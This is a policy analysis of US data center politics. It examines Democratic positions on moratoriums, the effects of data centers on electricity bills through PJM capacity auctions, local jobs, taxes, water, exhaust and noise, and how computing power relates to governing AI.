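Democratic strategists disagree more about how far the party should go in opposing data centers than about whether voters dislike them. In August, Lauren Egan of The Bulwark, a political news site, reported that data centers had become a frequent target of criticism in competitive races, but called them a "risky issue" (*Data Centers Are Suddenly Everywhere in Democratic Campaigns*). The pollster Zac McCrary told her that voters had already wanted a fight over utility bills, and data centers "gave voters a target". McCrary has an interest in this argument because his client Justin Pearson was running for Congress in Memphis on the issue.

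A halt would risk setting Democrats against construction unions they rely on for volunteers and endorsements. It could also let Republicans call them hostile to growth. Trump said in August that the jobs and taxes from data centers were "enormous" (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026, *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*). A party strategist could agree with McCrary about the anger and still prefer to run on "make them pay", which offends far fewer of the party's supporters.

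A candidate who promises a moratorium would also struggle to deliver it after the election, because a president could not impose one without Congress. Voters may then feel cheated. A promise to make companies pay for their power is easier to keep.

Progressive pollster Adam Carlson thinks caution is the bigger danger. He worried that Vance might back a moratorium before most Democrats did, and argued that any who followed him would look slow.

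Wisconsin offers some support for his view. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor and a Trump ally, ran advertisements against "data center David Crowley". Crowley, the Democrat, won, but he had to switch from opposing a moratorium to supporting one during the campaign, while Tiffany attacked him for his old position. A presidential candidate would be much less likely to do that unnoticed.

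Vance is a less likely rival on this issue than Carlson suggests. To support a moratorium, he would have to break with the president he serves, who has told towns to welcome data centers or be poor. In August, Vance defended Trump's message and asked companies to bring their own power. Other Republicans are freer to support a moratorium, and Josh Hawley has already called for one. But as long as Trump leads the party, a Democrat can draw a contrast with it by supporting strict conditions. Carlson's warning would be stronger if Republicans nominated someone who had broken with Trump over data centers.

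### The industry's answer to the midterms

Before the election, AI executives and Republicans privately admitted that they couldn't find a message to change public opinion quickly enough, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Industry officials expected to win the fight locally instead, with training programs, community funds and promises to pay for the power, water and infrastructure their data centers use. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, acknowledged that companies should have talked to residents before proposing projects.

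On November 5, two days after voters elected many candidates who had promised tougher rules, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers. It also asked federal, state and local governments to write "clear rules for how the industry builds". Diorio likewise said that developers had to keep trying to build trust with officials and communities. He expected the winners to try to deliver their promised moratoriums, but warned of "real world consequences". Before the election, he had complained to Heatmap, an energy news site, that data center policy tended to be reactive and heavy-handed.

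Asking for rules makes sense for a company that faces a possible ban. Clear rules would let OpenAI keep building and would bind competitors that might otherwise undercut its promises. They could also satisfy some politicians who campaigned for a halt. Crowley said on the same day that he was discussing disclosure of water and energy use, a requirement for community support, and protection for ratepayers. A company could accept all three if the details were right.

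Opponents such as Sanders had rejected voluntary promises well before OpenAI made its own. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted local and state moratoriums to stay in place until "terms of engagement" protected water and utility rates and made the host community rich (Grabien's *Abdul El-Sayed on Data Centers*). OpenAI also wants rules but has not offered to stop building until they exist.

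The AI Now Institute raises a different objection, that a company can keep its promises to a host town without helping the utility's other customers, whose bills may also rise. Developers also respond to local resistance by moving to neighboring districts with weaker protections, as when a project opposed in Memphis moved across the state line. If OpenAI offers the same terms everywhere, it would have less reason to move its own projects, but a rival that has promised nothing could still look for the town that asks for the least.

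## Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

The hopefuls disagree about whether to build data centers, but most of those who have spoken on the issue say households shouldn't have to pay for them. Households already pay for them in the territory of the grid operator PJM, which stretches from New Jersey to Chicago. The evidence is less clear elsewhere, because data centers don't seem to have raised bills in most of the country up to 2024, and may even have lowered them slightly, but most of the big AI centers weren't running yet.

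### How one customer changes everyone's bill

A utility has to pay for its power plants, lines and substations no matter how much electricity it sells. State regulators add up these costs, allow the company a profit on its investments, and divide the total among its customers, as the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026) explains. A new customer can therefore lower everyone's rates by sharing the fixed costs, or raise them by making the utility spend more.

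Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so it charges 10 cents per kWh. A data center that draws about 115 MW around the clock then buys another 1 billion kWh a year. If serving it costs the utility $50 million a year, the average price falls to about 9.5 cents. If serving it costs $150 million, the average rises to about 10.5 cents. Under this kind of pricing, rates go up only when the new electricity costs more per kWh to supply than the old average.

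Data centers can lower household bills where the grid has spare capacity. The Center cites an estimate that every 1,000 MW of new data centers could cut household bills by 1 to 2 percent at PG&E, a large California utility whose grid runs at 45 percent of capacity on average. But the grid may still lack spare capacity on the hottest afternoon of the year, and equipment has become more expensive.

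New lines and substations can raise bills. A data center usually pays for its own connection, but it may also require upgrades deeper in the network. Critics cited by the Center argue that utilities often classify these upgrades as benefiting all customers and charge all customers for them. Utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have a reason to build too much. If a data center closes early or never opens, other customers may have to pay for equipment meant to last 40 or 50 years.

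Data centers also affect the price of the electricity itself. Grid operators switch on the cheapest plants first, and in competitive markets the last plant they need sets the price for all of them. A large customer that runs day and night makes operators use expensive plants more often.

Many of those plants burn gas, so data centers could also raise bills by bidding up its price. This effect was probably small until recently. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that power plants serving data centers used about 2 percent of the gas consumed in the United States in 2024. Exports also tied American gas prices to a much larger world market, which limited the effect of extra demand at home. But the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has pushed American exports to capacity, so extra demand at home now raises the domestic price more.

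### How a capacity auction works

The clearest damage to household bills has come through PJM's capacity market. Besides selling electricity, the owner of a power plant can sell PJM a promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys these promises, called capacity, in an auction:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year, including demand from data centers that it expects to be running by then, and adds a safety margin.
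2. Plant owners offer capacity at a price per megawatt for each day of that year. Some customers offer to cut their use instead.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and works upward until it has enough. The last offer it accepts normally sets the price for all of them.
4. Utilities and other suppliers pay according to their customers' share of peak demand, and pass the cost on.

PJM pays one price for all the capacity it buys, so a few thousand extra megawatts of demand can be very expensive for households. The extra demand raises the price even of capacity from old plants that have served the same homes for decades.

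PJM (2026) announced that in July 2026 it bought 138,318 MW of the 139,595 MW on offer and fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, even counting utilities that arrange their own supply. The price hit the legal cap of $325 per megawatt-day, up from about $29 for the year that began in June 2024.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical Texas home's demand at the system's peak is twice its average. On that assumption, a household that uses 1 kilowatt on average, or about 730 kWh a month, accounts for 2 kilowatts (0.002 MW) of the peak. At $325 per megawatt-day, it pays 65 cents a day, or $19.50 over a 30-day month. At $29, it would pay $1.74 a month.

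The July price applies from June 2028 to May 2029, but the previous auction set a similar price, $333, for the year before. The example also assumes that the supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price. Some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts, and this partly or wholly protects their customers from that price.

### How much of the auction price comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that oversees PJM's markets, estimates what each capacity auction would have cost without data centers. It attributed $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost to them, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). Over four auctions, it attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion total to data centers.

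For the household in the example, 38 percent comes to about $7.40 a month. That is an upper limit, because the $6.3 billion includes what data centers will pay for their own capacity.

Most of the cost is for data centers that don't exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to data centers, including $6.2 billion to ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If some of them never open, households will have paid higher prices to prepare for them. In November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction planned for December until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

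Other analysts put more of the blame on PJM. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, attributes about half of the first big price jump, between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26, to growing demand, mostly from data centers. It attributes the rest to causes such as plant retirements and changes in the auction's rules. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros rebuilt PJM's planning model for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (2026), they argue that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

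These explanations can both be true. Even if a faulty model led PJM to buy too much capacity, data centers would still have made the excess more expensive. A better model or fewer data centers might each have saved billions, but the savings overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money twice.

High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, which would eventually bring prices down, but so far they have attracted very few. According to Utility Dive, the July auction drew only about 525 MW of new resources, including 208 MW from upgrades to existing plants. The total is less than a tenth of the shortfall. PJM's capacity market commits to a price for only one year, while a plant takes years to build and decades to pay off. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) reports that PJM itself has said the market can't secure enough supply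 because of this one-year commitment.

Shapiro deserves some credit for the cap, which grew out of an agreement he made with PJM. Without it, the July price would have been $554.72, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, and the household in the example would pay about $33 a month instead of $19.50. The cap's drawback is that it also limits what the owner of a new plant can earn. PJM arranged it for only four auctions, and July's was the third.

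### What the price studies found

From 2019 to 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases, and in some, prices fell after adjusting for inflation, the Center on Global Energy Policy reports. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) found the same pattern except in the PJM region, according to E3. In California, where residential prices rose most, wildfire costs alone add about 4 cents per kWh.

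This pattern doesn't prove that data centers lower prices. Developers look for cheap electricity, so they may build in states where prices would have stayed low anyway.

Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by the electricity industry, tried to get around this problem by predicting where data centers would go from the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow interstate highways. The 1947 planners did not choose routes with 2024 electricity prices in mind, so if states with more planned highway later got more data centers and lower electricity prices, after allowing for population and economic output, the data centers may have caused the difference.

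By one estimate, each 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4 percent between 2015 and 2024, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.1 to 1.2 percent. The effect was about half as large for 2019 to 2024 alone.

This is good evidence against the claim that data centers were raising bills all over the country before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered bills. The method assumes that, after accounting for population and output, the highway plan affected electricity prices only through data centers. But highways may also have influenced where people and factories settled and how much it costs to serve them. When the researchers compared changes within states without using the highway plan, they found an effect close to zero.

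The study's method is also badly suited to PJM. Data centers in Virginia can raise prices in West Virginia through a capacity auction, so comparing the two states may show no difference even if both are paying more. The study tests for effects on neighboring states, but the highway plan predicts data centers in those states too poorly for the results to be reliable.

The study's period matters even more, because its data end before June 2025, when, as Rhodium Group points out, PJM's high capacity prices began to reach supply contracts. LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends its price data through 2025. Average retail prices rose 2.5 percent after inflation that year, according to Storrow's *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (2026). Data centers were only one cause, but prices rose in 2025 in Virginia and Texas, two large data center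 markets where inflation-adjusted prices had been falling.

Studies of smaller areas find modest increases. A Georgia Tech working paper, summarized by E3, found that rates rose slightly in some counties after their first data center arrived. Researchers at the University of Southern California studied wholesale prices at individual points on the grid. They found that a first data center raised congestion costs, the extra cost of getting power through crowded lines, by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in its first year, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*. If a supplier passed all of that on, a household using 730 kWh a month would pay about $1.70 more. But utilities usually spread such costs over their whole territory, so the immediate neighbors would pay no more than anyone else.

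### What more data centers could do to bills in Texas

In their Texas study, Zhou and colleagues simulated a grid serving all 371 data center projects announced in the state (38,900 MW by 2030) and calculated the cheapest combination of new plants and lines. With 2023 weather, household costs in the summer half of the year rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $12 a month for a household using 730 kWh. With weather from other years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

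About a third of the increase came from new transmission lines. The rest came from wholesale electricity prices, which the data centers raised for everybody. This is a problem for any politician who promises that companies will pay for their own grid upgrades, because households would still pay about 1.1 cents more per kWh even if data centers paid for every new line in the model.

Allowing new gas plants beside the data centers helped more, reducing the modeled increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. With only a quarter of the announced data center demand, wholesale prices still added 0.67 cents, because even that demand required new plants, and their cost raised the price of all electricity.

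The model probably overstates the total, since developers won't build every announced project and some projects will use their own power. It also simplifies the grid and leaves out winter. Its most useful result is how it divides the total between lines and wholesale prices, because most proposals to protect households focus on the lines.

### Separate rates and minimum payments

Utilities group customers into classes, such as households or factories, and set rates for each. If a data center joins an existing class, the utility averages its costs with those of the other customers in that class. A separate class for very large customers lets regulators charge them for the power lines and plants they need.

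Minimum-payment contracts protect other customers if a data center uses less power than it asked for. For example, a developer that reserves 200 MW and agrees to pay for at least 80 percent of it for 12 years must pay for 160 MW even if the finished center uses only 50 MW. Some contracts also require money up front or a fee for leaving early, because a bankrupt developer can't keep paying. Watten and colleagues report that Kansas, Michigan and Delaware are among the states that have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts.

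There is very little direct evidence that these arrangements prevent cost shifting. Most are new and won't really be tested until a big data center closes or turns out much smaller than planned. In a study for Virginia's legislative audit commission, E3 found no sign that data centers had shifted costs onto households. This suggests that the old rates protected households in the largest data center market, but it doesn't show whether new rates will do so when demand grows much faster.

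Many data centers buy power under confidential contracts, often at a discount, so consumer advocates can't check whether the price covers the utility's costs. Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark* warns that Mississippi households could be paying for data centers there because the legislature has removed the standard protections for ratepayers.

Special rates can work only where a state adopts them. PJM has proposed a separate "backstop" auction to buy new capacity, but it told federal regulators that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM can charge a utility for new plants, but the state decides how much of that cost households pay. The legislation that Senate Democrats blocked in September would have left that decision to the states.

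Even under a perfectly designed rate, a data center could pay the full cost of its lines, buy its electricity at the wholesale market price, and still raise that price for everyone else. To avoid that, it would have to bring enough new supply to match its demand, at the right time and in the right part of the grid.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The pledge that Trump obtained from seven technology companies in March 2026 covers many of the same risks. The companies agreed to accept separate rates and to pay for generating and delivery capacity whether or not they use it, according to a congress.wiki summary of a Senate resolution about the pledge. If they keep their word, other customers won't have to pay for their abandoned projects, which is about as much protection as a good minimum-payment contract gives.

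But the pledge is voluntary and doesn't cover the speculators behind many of Pennsylvania's proposals. The signatories also can't set their own rates, so a state regulator would have to approve a separate rate and write the promise into it. The regulator's order would then protect households, and the pledge would add little.

New power plants can also take years to arrive after a company agrees to pay for them. Watten and colleagues cite a backlog of orders for gas turbines, with waits of up to seven years, and a shortage of transformers. If a company's data center opens three years before the plant it has paid for, it will compete with households for existing supply until then. To protect bills in PJM, the pledge would need to make companies wait for the new supply or cut their use when power is short.

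### Which of the hopefuls' claims hold up

Van Hollen complains that Americans "subsidize" data centers. He is right about the burden in Maryland, which is in PJM, but "subsidize" is a little misleading because it implies that data centers pay less than it costs to serve them. That may happen under some secret contracts, but the better-documented problem is that data centers drive up a market price that everyone pays. His bill would address both problems to some extent.

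Moore's office can fairly blame data centers for part of the recent rise in Maryland's electricity bills, but not for most of the 44 percent increase since 2020, because high capacity prices didn't reach customers until 2025.

Ocasio-Cortez has spoken of higher electric bills near data centers. People far from any data center can also pay for them through the same utility or auction, so distance is mostly the wrong measure of who pays. Her moratorium would help in PJM, where forecasts of unbuilt data centers account for much of the cost, though the auctions have already set prices through May 2029. In places with plenty of spare capacity, households could miss out on a small saving if construction stopped.

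A town that used Khanna's right to refuse would still pay the higher capacity price if the developer built elsewhere in PJM.

Newsom is right that bills are a legitimate issue, although data centers are not the main reason California's are so high. His new laws are a sensible precaution. If data centers there pay for their connections and upgrades, they could help cover the cost of a grid that is already expensive for customers.

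Shapiro's standards fit the evidence best because they cover new power plants as well as power lines, though the turbine shortage will make them hard to meet quickly. Beshear demands that developers pay for all their power, but a data center could meet that demand by buying electricity from existing plants. In PJM, which includes part of Kentucky, that would still raise other people's bills.

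## What host communities gain and lose

Electricity costs spread over a utility or regional grid, but most of a data center's other effects are local. Neighbors hear the fans and breathe the generator exhaust, while the local government collects property tax. That tax is usually the main benefit, because a finished data center employs few people.

### Jobs promised and jobs measured

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026), a mid-sized data center can support 5,200 jobs. Totals like this usually include jobs in construction, at suppliers and at the shops where these workers spend their wages. The permanent staff is much smaller. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) puts it at 50 to 200 people for a typical hyperscale campus.

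A data center's effect on local employment is hard to measure because developers choose places that are already growing. *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a Brookings brief, compares places that got a large data center with places where a developer announced one and then cancelled it, which presumably also had suitable land, power and fiber-optic cables. In the first decade, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, but these are small industries in most places, so a typical host county gained only about 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, and home prices rose 2 to 5 percent.

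These results replace much more favorable ones from May, when Bahar and Wright estimated that the median host county had gained about 4,400 private-sector jobs after six years, including 500 in the information sector, and that wages had risen 3 percent. That version covered half as many facilities and compared host counties with counties that had never had a large data center. The new figure of 100 to 200 jobs covers only data processing and telecommunications, so it is closer in scope to the earlier information-sector estimate than to the private-sector total. The new results no longer show a wage gain, and the brief gives no estimate for total employment.

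Other studies find larger gains. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) reports that employment eventually rose by about 3.5 percent, and wages by 5 percent, in counties that got their first data center. It compared these counties with similar ones that had none, so its estimates may include growth that would have happened anyway. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this problem with the same method as the highway study of electricity prices, but used the historical geography of long-distance fiber routes instead of highways. It also found lasting gains in employment, and an effect on construction that was strongest in the early years.

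The comparison with cancelled projects is probably the best guide for a county considering one proposal, though Bahar and Wright had only 52 cancelled projects to study. Some developers may also have cancelled because the local economy was weakening, which would make data centers look more beneficial to local economies than they are.

Developers guarantee very few jobs. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, found 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers that guaranteed 465 jobs in total, or about 14 per data center. Roughly half of the agreements required no jobs. A separate state sales tax exemption requires 20 well-paid jobs from a smaller data center and 40 from a larger one. The state comptroller has audited 20 of the 138 data centers in that program. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in July that at least four had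 missed even those targets and will have to repay the tax.

### Local tax revenue

New Albany, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, has benefited from its roughly 40 data centers. The city gives them property tax breaks but requires them to bring in about as much revenue as offices or factories would. According to *The daunting economic decision on data centers* (Brown, 2026), special charges raised about $10 million in 2024, equal to nearly a fifth of the city's general fund revenue. One hyperscale center brought in as much as the local income tax on 2,000 employees earning $89,000 each.

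Local schools benefited too. One company bought hundreds of acres and got a tax break only on its buildings. The tax it paid on the land helped a school district go three years without asking voters for more money. Trump promised that data centers would lower taxes, but they seem mostly to have prevented increases, which is still a benefit.

The sums in Texas are much larger. A study for Texans for Economic Liberty, a business group, estimates that the state's operating data centers will pay $2.3 billion in local property tax in 2027. *How Data Centers Could Deliver $5 Billion Windfall for Texans by 2028* (Trapnell) reports that the total would reach $5.1 billion in 2028 with the projects now under construction. *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (Cobler, 2026) notes that the companies would keep billions more in tax breaks.

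About three-quarters of the money would go to school districts. But Texas generally gives a district less state aid as its property values rise, so much of this revenue would save the state money rather than increase funding for the host district's schools. In Georgia, a watchdog group warns that tax breaks for data centers could cost schools hundreds of millions of dollars (Jacobson, 2026, *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools*).

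### What states give up

The host community collects the property tax, but the state bears most of the cost of the sales tax exemption. Until 2022 the Texas exemption cost no more than $30 million a year. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that it will cost at least $1.3 billion in 2026.

Another figure for Texas, $3.3 billion, appears in Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026), which attributes it to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies. According to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate Lawmakers Reexamine Data Center Tax Breaks*, it is the comptroller's projection for the two-year 2028–29 budget, so the tax breaks would cost about $1.65 billion a year. The comptroller's office expects its next estimate to be significantly higher because about ten more data centers qualify every month.

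Virginia and Ohio each gave up about $1.6 billion in tax revenue through data center tax breaks in 2025. At least 14 states don't disclose how much they lose, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Good Jobs First.

The industry argues that jobs and local taxes make up for the lost revenue. Whether they do depends on how many data centers would have come without the exemption. *Testimony to Senate Finance Committee on Data Centers*, by the left-leaning policy group Every Texan, cites a 2025 study in Georgia which found that 70 percent of projects didn't need subsidies to locate there. If the same were true in Texas, the exemption would account for only 30 percent of the $2.3 billion in local tax forecast for 2027, or about $700 million. That is roughly half of what the state gives up in a year. On the 2028 forecast, it would account for about $1.5 billion, close to the projected cost, though the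 cost will probably rise too.

The exemption probably matters least to the biggest companies. Brookings found that state incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centers, where companies choose sites mainly for power, land and fiber. In counties where landlords build data centers and rent out the space, incentives equal 62 percent, but those centers create fewer jobs.

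Reason Foundation's *Texas' data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* defends the exemption on the grounds that it treats data centers like manufacturers. This principle is reasonable and doesn't depend on how many projects the exemption attracts. But a state that follows it still has to replace the lost revenue or cut services.

### One project: Meta's Hyperion

Meta is building its largest data center, Hyperion, in Richland Parish, a low-wage rural area in northeastern Louisiana. Fortune (2026) reports that the price rose from $10 billion when construction began in 2024 to more than $50 billion by July 2026. Before the July expansion, TechRadar put the tax breaks at more than $3 billion and the permanent jobs at 500, or more than $6 million per job. The tax breaks grow with every server Meta buys, so their final cost is probably higher, though the larger campus may also need more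 staff.

Meta expects substantial local tax revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026), but the company gave no amount. Offsetting the $3 billion tax exemption over its 20 years would take an average of $150 million a year. If all 500 permanent workers earned $100,000, Louisiana's 3 percent income tax would bring in at most $1.5 million of that. Nearly all the rest would have to come from property tax, purchases that the exemption doesn't cover, and other business that the project attracts.

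Richland Parish can't count on sales tax from the servers, because the rebate covers local as well as state sales tax, according to Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that announced the project. Meta has promised more than $200 million for roads, water systems and other local infrastructure. Residents will benefit from these improvements, although the campus probably needs many of them itself.

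Five hundred jobs would matter a great deal in a parish of about 20,000 people if residents got them. The AI Now Institute's *Provide High-Quality, Stable, and Local Jobs* recommends that localities require operators to hire locally and to employ staff directly instead of through subcontractors.

TechRadar also reports that house prices in the parish rose by more than 170 percent within months of the announcement. That is far above the 2 to 5 percent that Brookings found, and a few expensive sales can distort the average in a small place where few houses are sold. But the average local wage was only $870 a week, and renters on that income would feel even a much smaller increase.

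### Water

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, which they usually buy from the local utility. Most power plants that run on gas, coal or nuclear fuel also evaporate water, often far from the data center they supply. Cooling with air saves local water but usually takes more electricity, which may increase water use at the power plant.

Berkeley Lab's 2024 report estimated that American data centers used about 17.5 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity used about 211 billion. It projected that hyperscale centers alone would use 16 to 33 billion gallons directly in 2028. Even 33 billion gallons is only about 0.2 percent of what the country's public water systems withdraw in a year.

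A data center can still strain a small water system. Alvarez and colleagues found that public water withdrawals rose in counties where data centers grew, and stayed higher. Meta's campus east of Atlanta uses about 500,000 gallons of water a day, about a tenth of the county's total, The New York Times reported in 2025. That is enough for nearly 1,700 homes, assuming each uses 300 gallons a day. New Albany limits its data centers' water and sewer use through agreements with the developers, which a town can make before it approves a project.

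Residents near that campus have also complained about their water. Ocasio-Cortez said the brown water she showed to Congress came from Morgan County, one of four counties that jointly developed the industrial park where Meta built the campus. The best-known complaint comes from Beverly and Jeff Morris, who live about 1,000 feet from the site, in neighboring Newton County. They told the Times that after Meta started construction in 2018, their well began to fail and sediment began to clog their plumbing. A groundwater study commissioned by Meta found it unlikely that the data center had affected the local supply.

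If construction damaged the Morrises' well, the likely cause is digging that disturbed the ground, not the water Meta now uses for cooling, so their experience is weak evidence that AI is draining Georgia's aquifers. But it is a good reason to test neighbors' wells before digging starts, since a company's study years later is unlikely to convince residents. A town could also require the developer to replace any well that fails.

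### Exhaust from generators and turbines

Data centers usually keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and run them occasionally to test them. Some also burn gas on site as their main source of power. Diesel generators without pollution controls emit about 45 times as much nitrogen oxides per unit of electricity as gas plants do, according to figures in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). The ratio is about the same for soot and other particles. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone.

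But a backup generator may run for only 20 hours a year, while a main power plant runs nearly all the time. On the same figures, a gas plant running all year would emit as much nitrogen oxides as diesel generators of the same capacity would in about 190 hours. A data center that makes its own power from gas could therefore emit roughly ten times as much nitrogen oxides on site as one that uses the grid and tests its diesel generators for 20 hours a year. Actual emissions vary a lot with the equipment, and the gas figure assumes an efficient plant. Still, many of the 2028 hopefuls want data centers to bring their own power, which could protect electricity bills but worsen air quality for the neighbors.

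Doctors know that these pollutants are harmful, but researchers have hardly measured the harm near data centers. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han et al., 2024) estimated that pollution from American data centers and their power supply could cause up to $20 billion a year in health damage by 2030. The paper combined projected emissions with standard estimates of risk and did not study patients. Much of the damage would occur near distant power plants, not in the host community. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at a data center before it had a permit for them. City tests there in 2025 found no dangerous levels of pollution, but they were brief and left out ozone.

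Better evidence would require better records, but in 2026 the Trump administration was seeking to end public disclosure of data centers' air pollution, as Cohen noted in October. Without records, neighbors can't tell whether a center's diesel generators ran for 20 hours or 200. The quarterly reports required by the national moratorium bill would help. Congress could adopt that requirement without stopping any construction, and states could adopt it too.

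### Noise

Cooling equipment runs day and night, and people nearby often describe the sound as a hum or drone. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite measurements of 40 to 59 decibels in communities near data centers, compared with about 60 for ordinary conversation.

But a constant sound is worse at night. The EPA's guideline for avoiding annoyance outdoors, which is not a legal limit, is a 24-hour average of 55 decibels, with 10 decibels added to any noise at night. By that formula, a steady 49 decibels counts as about 55, so the upper half of the measured range exceeds the guideline. Long exposure to environmental noise is associated with poor sleep and heart disease, but most of that research concerns traffic and other sources. The evidence on data centers consists largely of measurements at individual sites.

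Operators can reduce the noise by running fans below full speed and enclosing generators. Google and Meta both took steps in New Albany after residents complained. Distance also helps, because sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A house 2,500 feet away, the distance Khanna proposes, would get about 14 decibels less than one 500 feet away. The drop would be smaller for a large campus, which has many fans spread over a wide area.

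### Rural and urban hosts

Yue and Zeng found that employment rose by about 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent in metropolitan counties after a first data center opened. The effects were negligible in less populous counties. A rural county may have to bring in the electricians, equipment suppliers and engineering firms that cities already have. Most planned data centers are in rural areas, so past averages probably overstate what their host communities will gain.

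A data center campus that would hardly affect a big city's budget can become a rural county's largest property taxpayer. The county then depends on one company, and because servers lose value quickly, its revenue can fall unless the operator keeps replacing them. A county can protect itself by negotiating minimum annual payments. Officials may have more bargaining power than they think, because AI companies are in a hurry to build. Darrell West of Brookings told Axios that growing opposition has given communities more leverage than they had a year ago.

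Rural residents also have more to lose in some ways. They are more likely to depend on private wells, and a hum that traffic would mask beside a highway is obvious on a quiet farm. In a city, though, more people breathe the exhaust from each generator.

Some rural towns badly want a data center. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium because it would have stopped a $550 million plan to turn a closed paper mill in Jay into a data center. She said she supported a pause in principle, and she signed a separate law that denies data centers state tax incentives.

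### What conditions can't fix

A town can prevent or reduce many of these harms by limiting water use, noise and the hours for testing generators, and by refusing to give tax breaks that cost more than the project brings in. It can write the limits into a community benefit agreement, but somebody has to measure the noise and water use afterwards, and the penalties have to be large enough to matter to a company the size of Meta.

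Conditions on a project don't help people who object to the building itself. A large campus replaces farmland or woods, brings years of construction traffic and may need new power lines across other people's property. Some residents will also reject a gas plant no matter what filters it has. At a state hearing in October on a plant for one of New Albany's data centers, 32 of 37 speakers opposed it, and the other five represented construction unions.

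Only a refusal prevents those losses, but it also costs the town the tax revenue, and if the developer builds elsewhere, the project will still emit greenhouse gases there. The old mill in Jay is already an industrial site, so good conditions on the project could address most of the harm a data center would do to the town. A farm county with few local contractors would get less work from the project, and if it had also been asked to give up most of the property tax, it would lose very little by refusing.

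## Would stopping data centers give the public control over AI?

A town that refuses a data center avoids its noise and exhaust, but an AI company can run the same models somewhere else. The national moratorium is meant to bring AI under control by stopping construction until Congress acts. Most of the other hopefuls treat data centers and AI safety as separate problems that need separate laws.

A national halt would probably slow AI a good deal. But it wouldn't give the public control unless Congress used the time to pass rules. Companies could keep training and running powerful models in the data centers they already have.

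### Leverage or separate laws

The threat of a halt might help Sanders get AI laws even if his bill never passes. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and has $20 million from Anthropic. He warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* that if the White House failed to get the light rules it wanted, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." A company that fears a moratorium may accept a licensing law it would otherwise have fought.

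Pritzker and Newsom have treated data centers and AI safety as separate issues. Pritzker paused tax breaks for data centers in June and signed an AI safety law in July, and neither measure depends on the other. The practical advantages are that a safety law can cover models that run in existing data centers, which a halt on construction can't, and that a rule on electricity rates can help households before there is any agreement on AI. The drawback is that a federal AI law would have to pass without a halt to push the industry toward a deal.

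### How computing power limits AI

Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations. How many a company can do depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are and how long they run. A company with fewer chips must train a smaller model or wait longer. Running the finished model also takes chips, so computing power limits how many people can use it at once and how many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) a company can run.

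Governments can control computing power more easily than software. Sastry and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) that large data centers are hard to hide, that governments can count and withhold chips, and that very few firms make the most advanced chips. By contrast, anyone with a copy of a finished model can pass it on.

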